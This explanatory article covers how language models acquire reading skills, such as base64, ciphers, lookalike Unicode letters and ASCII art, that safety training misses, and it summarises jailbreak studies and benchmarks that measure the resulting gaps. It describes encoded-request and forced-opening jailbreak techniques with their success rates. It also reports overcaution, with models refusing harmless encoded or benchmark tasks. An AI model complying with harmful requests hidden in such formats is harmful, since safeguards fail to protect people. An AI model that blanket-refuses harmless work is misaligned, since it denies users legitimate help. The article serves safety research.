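# Language-model skills that safety training does not cover, and how to find them

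## What it means for a model to have skills that safety training missed

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a reply by choosing one token after another. Developers train the model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict a very large, loosely sorted body of text and picks up most of its knowledge and skills. Later stages turn it into an assistant, and they include safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

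Pretraining text is far more varied than safety-training text, so a model can learn to read forms of writing in which it was never trained to refuse requests. Most of these skills are minor, such as reading base64 (an encoding that e-mail programs use for attachments), pictures made of punctuation marks, Arabic in Latin letters, or tables inside tables. An unusual format is any way of writing a request that keeps its meaning but is rare in safety training. A model may understand a request in such a format but respond as though it had no safety training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this failure mismatched generalization in 2023.

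### From web pages to an assistant

Most leading developers publish little about their training data, so the clearest figures come from projects that release everything, such as Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code, and the rest come from mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias. Nobody labels this text with right answers. The model is trained only to predict the next token, and it tends to learn any regularity that improves its predictions, from French grammar to the layout of a spreadsheet pasted into a forum. A shorter stage, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, along with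 some sample instructions.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains it to follow them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training pushes it toward those that score well, such as programs that pass their tests. Safety training is usually a portion of the examples in these stages rather than a separate stage.

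Datasets categorized as "safety" supply about 4% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts (89,642 of 2,268,468) for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons step by step, and 11,881 of the 200,000 preference-tuning prompts. The roughly 100,000 reinforcement-learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Pretraining determines most of what the model can read, and the pretraining mix contains about 43,000 documents for each safety prompt in supervised fine-tuning.

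The contrast is sharper in Apertus, an open model family from Swiss public institutions that aims at wide language coverage. The first release drew its pretraining text from 1,811 languages and its post-training text, used in all training after the base model, from 149 (*Apertus*, 2025). For the next release, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,707,851 text examples for supervised fine-tuning, of which 13,765, about one in 270, come from a safety dataset. The preference data also includes some safety prompts. The smaller of the release's two models then went through a short final stage on 8,354 safety prompts, meant to bring its answers closer to a published charter of values. Xu and colleagues found that making this last set larger gave no measurable advantage on the usual benchmarks, which helps explain why safety data stays small. However, those benchmarks might not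 show a gain in formats they don't test.

Even these modest counts overstate how much training goes into recognizing harm, because models learn to refuse requests for many reasons. The Olmo team's safety data includes CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 6,526 CoCoNot prompts by type, and only 2,596 of them raise safety concerns. The others include incomplete questions and requests for things a model cannot do.

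Some refusals also come from earlier stages of training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, before any instruction tuning, on 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similarly alarming wording. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. A likely source is midtraining, which already included instruction examples from an earlier project, Tülu 3. The Olmo team took its later safety prompts from the same project. Skills from pretraining and refusals from safety training are therefore less separate than the usual account suggests, although the imbalance in quantity and variety remains.

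Three terms from security work recur in this field. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. A red team is a group that searches for jailbreaks on the developer's behalf, before attackers find them. A system's attack surface is the set of all routes by which a hostile input can reach it. A language model's attack surface includes every form of writing it can read, so a new reading skill enlarges the attack surface even if nobody knows the model has that skill.

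Safety training is only one of several protections. According to the second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. If safety training missed a format, whether a harmful request in that format succeeds depends partly on whether the other safeguards can interpret it.

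### A harmless example: "Cat" in base64

Base64 is a way to write any computer data using only 64 common characters: capital and lowercase letters, the ten digits, and two symbols. It exists because older email systems could carry plain text safely but not pictures or programs.

A computer normally stores each letter as an eight-bit number. The letters of "Cat" are 67 (01000011), 97 (01100001) and 116 (01110100), which together make a string of 24 bits. Base64 splits this string into four groups of six bits and uses the value of each group to look up a character in a fixed list: A to Z (0 to 25), a to z (26 to 51), the digits 0 to 9 (52 to 61) and two symbols (62 and 63).

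| Six bits | Value | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 010000 | 16 | Q |
| 110110 | 54 | 2 |
| 000101 | 5 | F |
| 110100 | 52 | 0 |

Base64 encodes "Cat" as "Q2F0", and anyone with the Base64 table can reverse it. A word's encoding can depend on the text before it. With a space in front, " Cat" becomes "IENhdA==", because the space changes how the later bits are grouped. A model that had only memorized "Q2F0" would not recognize the word there.

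A model could learn to read base64 from web text without being deliberately taught. Base64 is common on the web, in e-mail archives, in the source code of pages and in programming tutorials that print an encoded string next to its meaning. A model that has picked up the mapping can more easily predict the next token in such a tutorial. The filters that developers run over web text probably remove some of this material but not all of it. Ettinger and colleagues keep only English pages and discard those with too many symbols or too few letters, but base64 consists mostly of letters, and an English tutorial with a few encoded lines would probably pass. Code repositories are another source. None of the fine-tuning sources that the Olmo and Apertus teams list has encodings as its subject, although the larger collections may contain stray examples.

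A model may learn to read base64 this way, but not every model does. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that none of them could decode it. Finding out which skills a model has picked up therefore requires testing that model.

### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is the set of abilities that a model already has but that its developers and users have not yet discovered or used. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, applied the term to GPT-4 in the week OpenAI released it. GPT-4 performed much better than its predecessor, accepted images and could take in longer texts. In *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) concluded that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's "capability surface", and that people would map it collectively over the following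 years. He added that nobody therefore knew "the full extent of plausible misuses or harms".

The word "overhang" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. *Hardware overhang*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses it to mean that the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. That meaning concerns how suddenly AI might spread, not what a particular model can read.

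Since early 2026, OpenAI has used "capability overhang" in an economic sense. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the term as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applies it to the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had heard the phrase repeatedly at that year's Davos meeting. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), took OpenAI's talk of a gap as a way of not admitting that its product lacked a clear market. This economic sense concerns abilities that OpenAI already advertises, whereas Clark was writing about abilities that OpenAI did not know were in the model it was selling.

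Researchers disagree about whether the overhang in Clark's sense has shrunk since GPT-4. Those who think it has argue that developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards models for solving problems, which should draw out most of the skill that was easy to reach. On this view, one can roughly bound what remains by assuming, conservatively, that with better elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) a model could do as well on messier tasks as it does on the kinds of task that training rewarded. They add that when current models fail, the cause often looks like a lack of ability rather than poor prompting.

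Sceptics reply that companies move on to the next model before they have finished exploring the last one, and that most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release. The arrival of models that reason at length before answering was also a sign that earlier post-training had left a good deal of ability unused. Sceptics also object that the bound covers only tasks somebody has thought of.

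According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. This could mean that developers are using up the overhang, or that pretrained models held more of it than people had supposed. Among the open projects, Xu and colleagues saw no plateau in their smaller model's scores when they ended reinforcement learning, and Ettinger and colleagues stopped their largest run before performance had levelled off. Both had limited computing budgets, so their results are weak evidence about the biggest companies. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and preference tuning on short texts also improved the handling of long documents, which suggests that elicitation spreads somewhat beyond the tasks that training rewards.

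The overhang has probably shrunk for tasks like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and customers will pay for it. There is much less reason to think so for niche reading skills. The reinforcement-learning prompts for Apertus 1.5 are mostly mathematics, checkable instructions, code, translated reasoning puzzles and images, and none would reward a model for reading an obscure encoding. They do include 27,000 problems about tables, which are an unusual format. If such training improves a model's reading of tables but never shows it a harmful request inside one, shrinking the overhang could widen the safety gap instead of closing it, though this is a conjecture that the Apertus team did not test.

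### When a niche skill becomes a safety problem

Most hidden skills are harmless. A format creates a safety problem only when the model can read it and the model's refusals in that format no longer depend on whether the content is harmful. Each condition needs its own measurement.

Reading ability is how accurately a model recovers the meaning of text in a given format, measured separately from whether it answers or refuses. To measure whether refusals depend on harmfulness, a tester needs harmful requests and matching harmless ones, all in the same format. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the harm gap is the refusal rate on the harmful requests minus the rate on the harmless ones. The gap is 1 if the model refuses all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, and 0 if its refusals don't depend on the content, including when it refuses everything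 or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. In plain text, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. The team then replaced letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets and put the text in a template that labeled it as encoded. Llama could still read the text well, but it refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, so the gap fell to zero.

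Other results from the same tests show why both measurements are needed. Mistral-7B could not read the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics, so its refusal of every request written in them was not evidence of safety. Qwen2.5-7B could read the letters, and its refusals still depended on the content of the requests, since it refused 86% of the harmful ones and 9% of the harmless ones.

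A shrinking gap also means different things depending on which rate changes. Llama's gap closed because the model began refusing everything, which frustrates honest users but provides little harmful help. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal is the wrong response to such text, since few legitimate users send it. A fall in refusals of harmful requests is more dangerous, and Tülu-3-8B came closer to that. It read the mathematical letters without difficulty, but switching to them from plain text cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 44% and of harmless requests from 16% to 6%. A reply that does not refuse is not always harmful, so these figures do not show what share of requests the model fulfilled.

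## Why safety training covers less than the model can read

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why the best chat models of the time still answered some harmful requests, although OpenAI and Anthropic had put a lot of work into training them to refuse. One is competing objectives, where the things a model has learned to do conflict with one another. The other is mismatched generalization, where safety training fails to reach inputs that the model can otherwise handle. Later studies of such failures usually start from this explanation.

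### Conflict and missing coverage

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These habits usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict. Along with a harmful request, a user might ask the model to start its answer with a cheerful line that rarely precedes a refusal in ordinary text. The model writes the line because the instruction looks harmless, and its pretraining then makes a refusal unlikely. To check whether the line itself mattered, Wei and colleagues compared it with a plain greeting. GPT-4 complied with 7 of 32 harmful requests when they asked for the cheerful opening, and with 2 of 32 when they asked for the greeting.

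They trace this conflict to how developers train chat models. OpenAI's published method for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards the model for giving answers that people prefer and for still predicting pretraining text well, and penalizes it for drifting too far from its starting point. Training therefore balances safety against other goals, and making the model larger does not remove the need to do so.

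Mismatched generalization occurs without such a conflict when a model can follow instructions in some form of text but its training to refuse harmful ones doesn't carry over to that form. The main example was base64, which Wei and colleagues thought was probably too unnatural to appear in safety data.

To test both ideas, they presented harmful requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in 30 ways, one of which was to send the request unchanged. A curated set of 32 requests came from the developers' own red-teaming: all 16 harmful examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 16 more adapted from an Anthropic dataset. The developers had already used these requests to improve their models, so a failure on them is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar topic. A second set contained 317 requests written by GPT-4, limited to ones that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when sent unchanged.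 The researchers did not look at this set until they had collected the data, and ran only the three strongest attacks on it.

The researchers read every reply themselves and labeled it as one of three things: a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear. Unclear replies showed no understanding of the request or strayed from it. Without this label, a garbled reply would have to count as a refusal or a success for the attacker, and it is neither. The labels didn't measure whether an on-topic answer was correct or useful.

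Zhang and colleagues also sent one harmless request through each of the 30 methods to check whether the model could still do an ordinary task in that form. They point out that this single prompt tested capability rather than refusals. It can help show that a model cannot read a format, but it cannot measure a harm gap.

### A new skill can open a new gap

The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing models that could read a format with models that could not. ROT13, in the table below, is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. All figures are for the 32 curated requests.

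| Model and format | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain text | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with almost none of the base64 requests because it could not read them. It gave unclear answers to 91% of them and also failed on the harmless request in base64. GPT-4 gave no unclear answers and complied with 11 of the same 32 requests (34%), compared with one in plain text, so the more capable model was less safe in this format. GPT-4 still mostly could not read ROT13, but Wei and colleagues warned that its successor might.

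When a model passes a safety test in a format it cannot read, the developer therefore learns nothing about how the next model will do. With the same safety data, the gap will appear once the model learns to read the format. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling alone does not solve the problem, because it adds skills without adding refusals to match. They called for safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

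Work from 2026 shows the same thing happening with harder ciphers, whose difficulty offers less protection as models improve. According to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the newest models can communicate in a cipher in which GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced gibberish, and this ability made possible an attack that had not worked before. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that weaker models lose much of their accuracy on benchmark tasks when they use complex ciphers, and that this loss shrinks as models become more capable.

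The 2023 comparison warrants some caution because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo probably differed in much besides size, including their safety training, and OpenAI has not published the details. Scale also closed some gaps, since role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. GPT-4 refused two thirds of the base64 requests, which would be very unlikely if its safety training applied only to plain text. The 34% figure comes from a version of the test that also required an encoded reply. When only the request was in base64, GPT-4 complied with 3 of 32. Safety training seems to have partly carried over to base64, but to have been easier to overcome there.

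### Why following instructions might carry further than refusing

Missing data cannot fully explain why GPT-4's instruction-following extended further than its refusals. The examples that taught it to follow instructions probably contained about as little base64 as the examples that taught it to refuse, yet it readily followed instructions written in base64.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) offer one possible reason, from a different setting, in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The agents learn by copying a teacher on some tasks and then have to manage new ones. Slutzky and colleagues argue that the safe way to do a task can depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than the plain way of doing it does. If so, examples of safe behaviour are less useful to an agent on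 new tasks, even when it has learned those examples perfectly.

They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. A list of numbers, x, describes the state of a machine, such as its position and speed. At each step the agent chooses an action u, and the next state is

Ax + Bu + Dw

where the matrices A, B and D are fixed and w is a random disturbance. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets how much each kind of deviation from zero costs. A fixed matrix R sets the cost of the actions themselves. Control theory gives the best rule for each task in the form u = K(Q)x. If safety is ignored, the best rule is K_unsafe(Q). The safe rule, K_safe(Q), gives the best result under the worst disturbances that could occur within a fixed limit.

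Learning to handle new tasks here means learning the function that turns Q into K. Slutzky and colleagues measure how hard this is by the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Suppose the constant is L and the agent knows the right rule for one task. The right rule for another task at distance d may then differ from it by as much as L × d. The steeper the function, the less one example reveals about its neighbours. Their main theorem says that, under certain conditions,

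Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).

The bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how closely A, B and R line up. The proof gives an upper bound on the steepness of the ordinary rule and a lower bound on the steepness of the safe one. It gets the lower bound by splitting the problem into one-dimensional pieces that have exact solutions.

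In one dimension, if B and R are both 1, then α is 1 and c is 1/(6A). With A = 0.05, the formula guarantees that the safe rule is at least 3.3 times as steep as the ordinary one. With A = 0.25, c is 0.67, so the safe rule could be flatter than the ordinary one. When Slutzky and colleagues estimated the constants by computer, the safe rule was consistently steeper, even when c was below one or the theorem's conditions did not hold.

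They then compared the two kinds of teacher in experiments. The errors below measure how far the agent's actions were from its teacher's. The scales differ between settings, so the errors are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, perfect training | Safe | 0 | 1,265.53 |
| | Ignores safety | 0 | 14.16 |
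| Simulated drone | Avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In the last setting, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned from GPT-5.2 to use customer-management software in a simulated browser. The safe version of the teacher had rules, such as warning the user about an invalid e-mail address before continuing. The Llama model's error rose on new tasks by about 1 point when it had learned from the ordinary teacher and by more than 9 points when it had learned from the safe one.

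None of these experiments involves refusals or unusual formats, and they apply to base64 less directly than it may seem. In the control problem, the right action changes quickly from task to task. But rewriting a harmful request in base64 doesn't change the right decision, so an ideal safety rule would treat both versions the same way.

Following instructions may generalize to encoded text better than refusing does because refusing depends more on the content of the request. The rule "do what the text asks" is much the same for every request, but the rule for refusing has to separate a question about killing a computer process from one about killing a person, so a small change in wording can reverse the right answer. A model that learns to refuse from a limited set of plain-text examples may come to depend partly on cues in the wording, and an encoding removes those cues while leaving the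 instruction readable to the model. This explanation is a conjecture that the work of Slutzky and colleagues makes plausible but does not test.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes results implying that training cannot guarantee safety against jailbreaks if it only makes bad behaviour less likely without removing it. On this view, the model still has the harmful skill, and an attacker only has to find an input for which training did not make the behaviour unlikely enough. This limit applies whatever the cause of the gap in safety training.

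### How uneven the protection is

A model that resists one kind of jailbreak can be much weaker against another, which suggests that safety training generalizes less well than reading does. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Many of the tests have categories, such as topics of harm or types of attack. For each model and test, the researchers subtracted the worst category score from the best, then averaged the differences. The average gap for jailbreak tests was 47.0 points out of 100, the largest of the nine areas they studied. It was 16.8 for tests that use direct harmful requests, where the categories are mostly topics. So a model's refusals varied much more with the form of an attack than with the subject of the request.

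Deniz and colleagues also report how well models judge the sentiment of ordinary text rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or a tweet, or with typing errors added. The average gap on this task was only 13.6 points. They conclude that current safety training works like overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but not the principle behind them.

The contrast fits mismatched generalization but does not prove it. A Shakespearean film review is a much milder change than a cipher. Most models score above 90 on direct harmful requests, which leaves little room for a large gap between topics. Some attacks are also stronger than others, and the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of categories. The researchers also did not examine each model's training data.

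Their scores for individual models do show how narrow an improvement can be. On a test built from published ciphers, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 72 out of 100 for resistance and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost 100, while Grok 3 mini scored 74 and Grok 4 Fast almost 100. Developers have apparently dealt with these ciphers. But on a test in which another language model keeps rewording the request until it gets through, Grok 4 Fast scored 23 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 96 on the ciphers, scored 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted well on both tests. Lower scores are no surprise, because an attacker that adapts is harder to resist than a fixed list of ciphers. Still, a drop of more than 70 points suggests that what Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash learned about ciphers did not help them much against other attacks.

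The high cipher scores could also come from models refusing every request written in cipher, since the test sends only harmful ones. Claude v1.3 did something similar with role play in 2023. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same form. For each of the 32 curated requests, at least one other attack still worked.

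A model that resists several attacks separately can still fail when they are combined. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that combined attack techniques often succeeded against one open OpenAI model, even though it mostly withstood each technique alone.

### Telling the explanations apart

When a model behaves badly in an unusual format, at least three explanations are possible. The model may be unable to read the format, its safety training may have included nothing like it, or an instruction sent with the request may have made the model less likely to refuse. These explanations call for different remedies, but the refusal rate on harmful requests does not distinguish between them.

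Poor reading is the easiest possibility to check, by giving the model harmless tasks in the same format. The check matters because a model can seem to refuse requests it cannot read. In one variant of the base64 test, the researchers labelled 53% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies as refusals and the rest as unclear, although the model showed no sign of being able to read base64. The same check matters for rare languages and scripts, which models often read badly.

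A researcher can test whether missing data causes a failure by adding the data and seeing whether the failure goes away. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often answered harmful requests when they were phrased as questions about the past. The training set combined ordinary conversations with 394 such questions, which were based on 50 harmful requests and each paired with a refusal. When refusals made up only 2% of the training set, attacks that allowed 20 attempts succeeded for 24% of requests, and the model wrongly refused 6% of borderline harmless ones. Larger shares of refusals led to more wrong refusals. The study concluded that developers can defend against this particular rewording by adding examples of it.

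That result is consistent with missing examples being the cause, but it doesn't prove it, because extra practice in refusing might have made the model more cautious in general. A better test would be to train a second copy of the model on the same number of refusals of present-tense requests. If that copy improved just as much on past-tense questions, the lack of past-tense examples could not have been the main problem.

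Testing the effect of instructions requires a different control. The template that Zhang and colleagues put around their encoded requests also asks the model to work with the encoding, and that instruction might itself affect the model. They therefore ran a scaffold condition, in which they kept the template but left the request in plain language. For Llama-3.1-8B, the template alone reduced the harm gap from 83 percentage points to 16. For Qwen2.5-7B, it made almost no difference (82 points against 80), and the gap fell to 55 only when the researchers also switched to the lookalike letters.

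With the template added to plain text, however, all four models refused harmful requests about as often as before or more often. Llama's gap shrank because it began refusing more harmless requests, 83% instead of 10%. Tülu-3-8B refused 98% of harmful requests in plain text with the template. If the template has a similar effect around bold mathematical letters, the letters themselves caused Tülu's drop to 44% in that format, as mismatched generalization would predict.

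Base64 was Wei and colleagues' leading example of missing coverage in 2023, but a conflict between following instructions and refusing probably contributed too. GPT-4's compliance rose from 9% to 34% when it was also instructed to reply in base64. Wei and colleagues suggest that once a model has begun a reply in encoded text, a refusal becomes a less likely continuation, as it does after a cheerful opening line.

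Researchers can also tell the two apart by looking inside a model. They can sometimes find a direction in its internal activity (a pattern that grows stronger or weaker) that tracks whether a request is harmful, and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. If the problem is conflict, the harm signal should be present while the refusal signal is weak. If safety training never reached the format, both might be weak. *HARC* (2026) found both cases. A well-known role-play prompt suppressed only the refusal signal. An attack that presents the request as a coding task suppressed both signals, so the model's activity resembled its response to a harmless prompt.

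In the coding case, the harm signal partly returned once the model was writing its answer, which suggests that the model could recognize the harm but did so too late to refuse. It is not settled whether the same is true of encoded text. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect harm from the internal activity of their four models but withdrew the result because they had tested their detector on the prompts they had used to build it. They leave open whether the information about harm is lost in an encoding or is present but has no effect.

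Wei and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they could not see what OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, a researcher can search the released safety data to confirm that a format is absent, then check that the model can read the format before measuring the harm gap. If the gap were just as small in formats that the safety data did contain, missing examples would be a poor explanation for it.

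## Encodings, ASCII art, structured layouts and tool calls

Language models read some formats much better than others. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model works from that sequence rather than from letters or shapes. This works much better for ordinary sentences than for encoded strings, drawings made of characters and deeply nested data. Tool calls, the structured messages through which a model operates other software, raise a different problem because the model has to write the unusual format rather than read it.

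### Base64

Base64 turns every three characters into four, so a model decoding a string has to identify where each group of four begins. Tokens rarely line up with these groups. One token may hold five characters of the code and the next only two. The model has to recover the spelling of each token, track its position in the string and combine information across tokens. If it must give only the final answer, it has to do all this without writing out intermediate steps.

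*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, measures how often models encode and decode Base64 correctly. It began as a side project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The benchmark uses 1,700 generated texts, 50 for each of 34 types, from common words and error messages to long strings of random characters. Models had to encode and decode each text without tools, for a total of 3,400 tasks. They could not reason before answering, except for GPT-5, which used minimal reasoning because OpenAI's API does not let users turn reasoning off entirely.

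The scores use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, "cot" is at distance 1 from "cat". The benchmark scales this distance by length, so a perfect answer has a similarity of 1. For encoding tasks, a program first decodes the model's answer, and an answer that is not valid base64 scores 0.

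Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 got 65.8%. Many of the wrong answers were nearly correct. When a similarity of 0.95 was enough to pass, which allows about six wrong characters in a string of 130, the two Claude models scored 91.6% and 89.7%. A few wrong characters hardly affect the meaning of an English sentence, so the exact-match score probably understates how well these models would understand a request in base64. Most models decoded better than they encoded. Models of about 8 billion parameters mostly failed, as did the four small models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

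Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of strings of 130 random characters and perfectly encoded 42%. It could not have memorized these strings, because nobody had written them before. Each contains 44 groups of up to three characters. If errors in different groups were independent, decoding all 44 groups correctly 58% of the time would require almost 99% accuracy on each group. The benchmark's author therefore concludes that the larger models run something like the decoding algorithm. The smallest models handled some common words and technical phrases but not random characters, as one would expect if they were recalling encodings from their pretraining text.

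The random strings do not entirely rule out memorization. Base64 converts each group of three characters separately, so a model might have learned the codes for many groups and look them up in turn. With 62 letters and digits there are 238,328 possible groups, which is a lot to memorize but not obviously too many for a large model. The difference matters little for safety, because a model that looks up groups and joins them in the right order can still read new sentences. Either method has limits, and no model correctly encoded a random string of about 1,700 characters or more.

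Recent models read short base64 texts almost perfectly. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are among their developers' smaller and cheaper models, each recovered at least 86 of 87 short messages. This result does not show how much models have improved since 2025, because *Base64Bench* includes much longer and harder strings.

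Refusals can also keep researchers from measuring a reading skill. *Base64Bench* leaves out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the tasks or set off their output filters too often. The test data was harmless, but some of it imitated passwords and access keys. The author suspected that these models would have scored highest.

Neither of these studies measured refusals of harmful requests. The earlier finding that GPT-4 complied with about a third of such requests in base64 dates from 2023, and some recent evidence concerns content guards, which are separate models that label each request safe or unsafe. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The general-purpose models underlying the guards could not decode any prompts in base64, hexadecimal or binary, and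 the guards blocked at most 2 prompts in 100 in encodings of this kind.

A developer who put one of these guards in front of a model that reads base64 well would therefore get almost no protection in that format. This is the lack of safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues warned about. But both guards have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger commercial guard may read more. Guards can also fail for reasons other than poor reading. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues put invisible characters between the letters of harmful prompts, they could sometimes detect the harmful meaning in the internal activity of a guard that had labelled the prompt safe.

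### Pictures made of characters

ASCII art is drawing with the letters, digits and punctuation marks on a keyboard. A person can see at a glance that these five lines form the letter H:

```
#   #
#   #
#####
#   #
#   #
```

The model receives one line after another, separated by line-break characters, so the left-hand stroke consists of characters 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25. To recognize them as a vertical line, the model has to work out where each one falls within its own line. Tokens make this harder, because a tokenizer may turn the five marks in the middle line into one token and split the other lines into several. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, suspect that this is the main obstacle. They show a small drawing of a dog that a tokenizer cut into 13 pieces without regard to which characters were above or below each other.

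In 2024 models were very poor at reading ASCII art. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 2 on single letters and digits drawn in 234 fonts. GPT-4 did best, but it identified only 25.2% of them correctly, and only 3.3% of drawings with two to four characters in a row. Giving the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step barely helped. The researchers also found that ASCII art could still get harmful requests past the safety training of all five models, which they attribute partly to the models inferring from context what they could not read. A low score on isolated drawings is therefore weak evidence that a model will miss the meaning of a whole message.

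Later benchmarks use ASCII drawings of things. The one by Jia and colleagues contains 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts, and the model picks what each drawing shows from four answers. Guessing would get 25% right on average, and three people averaged 98.3%. The researchers removed words from the drawings and took the wrong answers from related concepts, so a model could not succeed by reading a caption or eliminating absurd options.

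When the drawing was supplied as text, GPT-5 scored highest, almost 20 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek-V3. Most models scored much closer to chance. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part-by-part explanations of each drawing raised its score from 28.3% to 35.7%, enough for fifth place. Fine-tuning it on drawings and answers alone lowered its score slightly, to 26.2%. This suggests the small model lacked the skill, rather than having it and failing to use it.

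Jia and colleagues think the successful fine-tuning taught the model to recognize fragments and combine them, so it may not have learned to see shapes. Models given the drawings as text also did better on short ones, where an identifying detail, such as an animal's face, can fit into a few consecutive characters instead of spreading over several lines as it does in larger drawings.

A second benchmark, *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), has 5,135 drawings in 752 classes, again with four possible answers. The table gives the percentage each model got right when given the drawing as text and as an image.

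| Model | As text | As an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.5% | not tested |

GPT-5-mini did worse on text than the older GPT-4o-mini, so newer models don't always read niche formats better. The 50-token limit on answers may have held GPT-5-mini back, since it is designed to reason before it answers. These scores are not comparable with those from Jia and colleagues' benchmark, which uses different drawings and different wrong answers.

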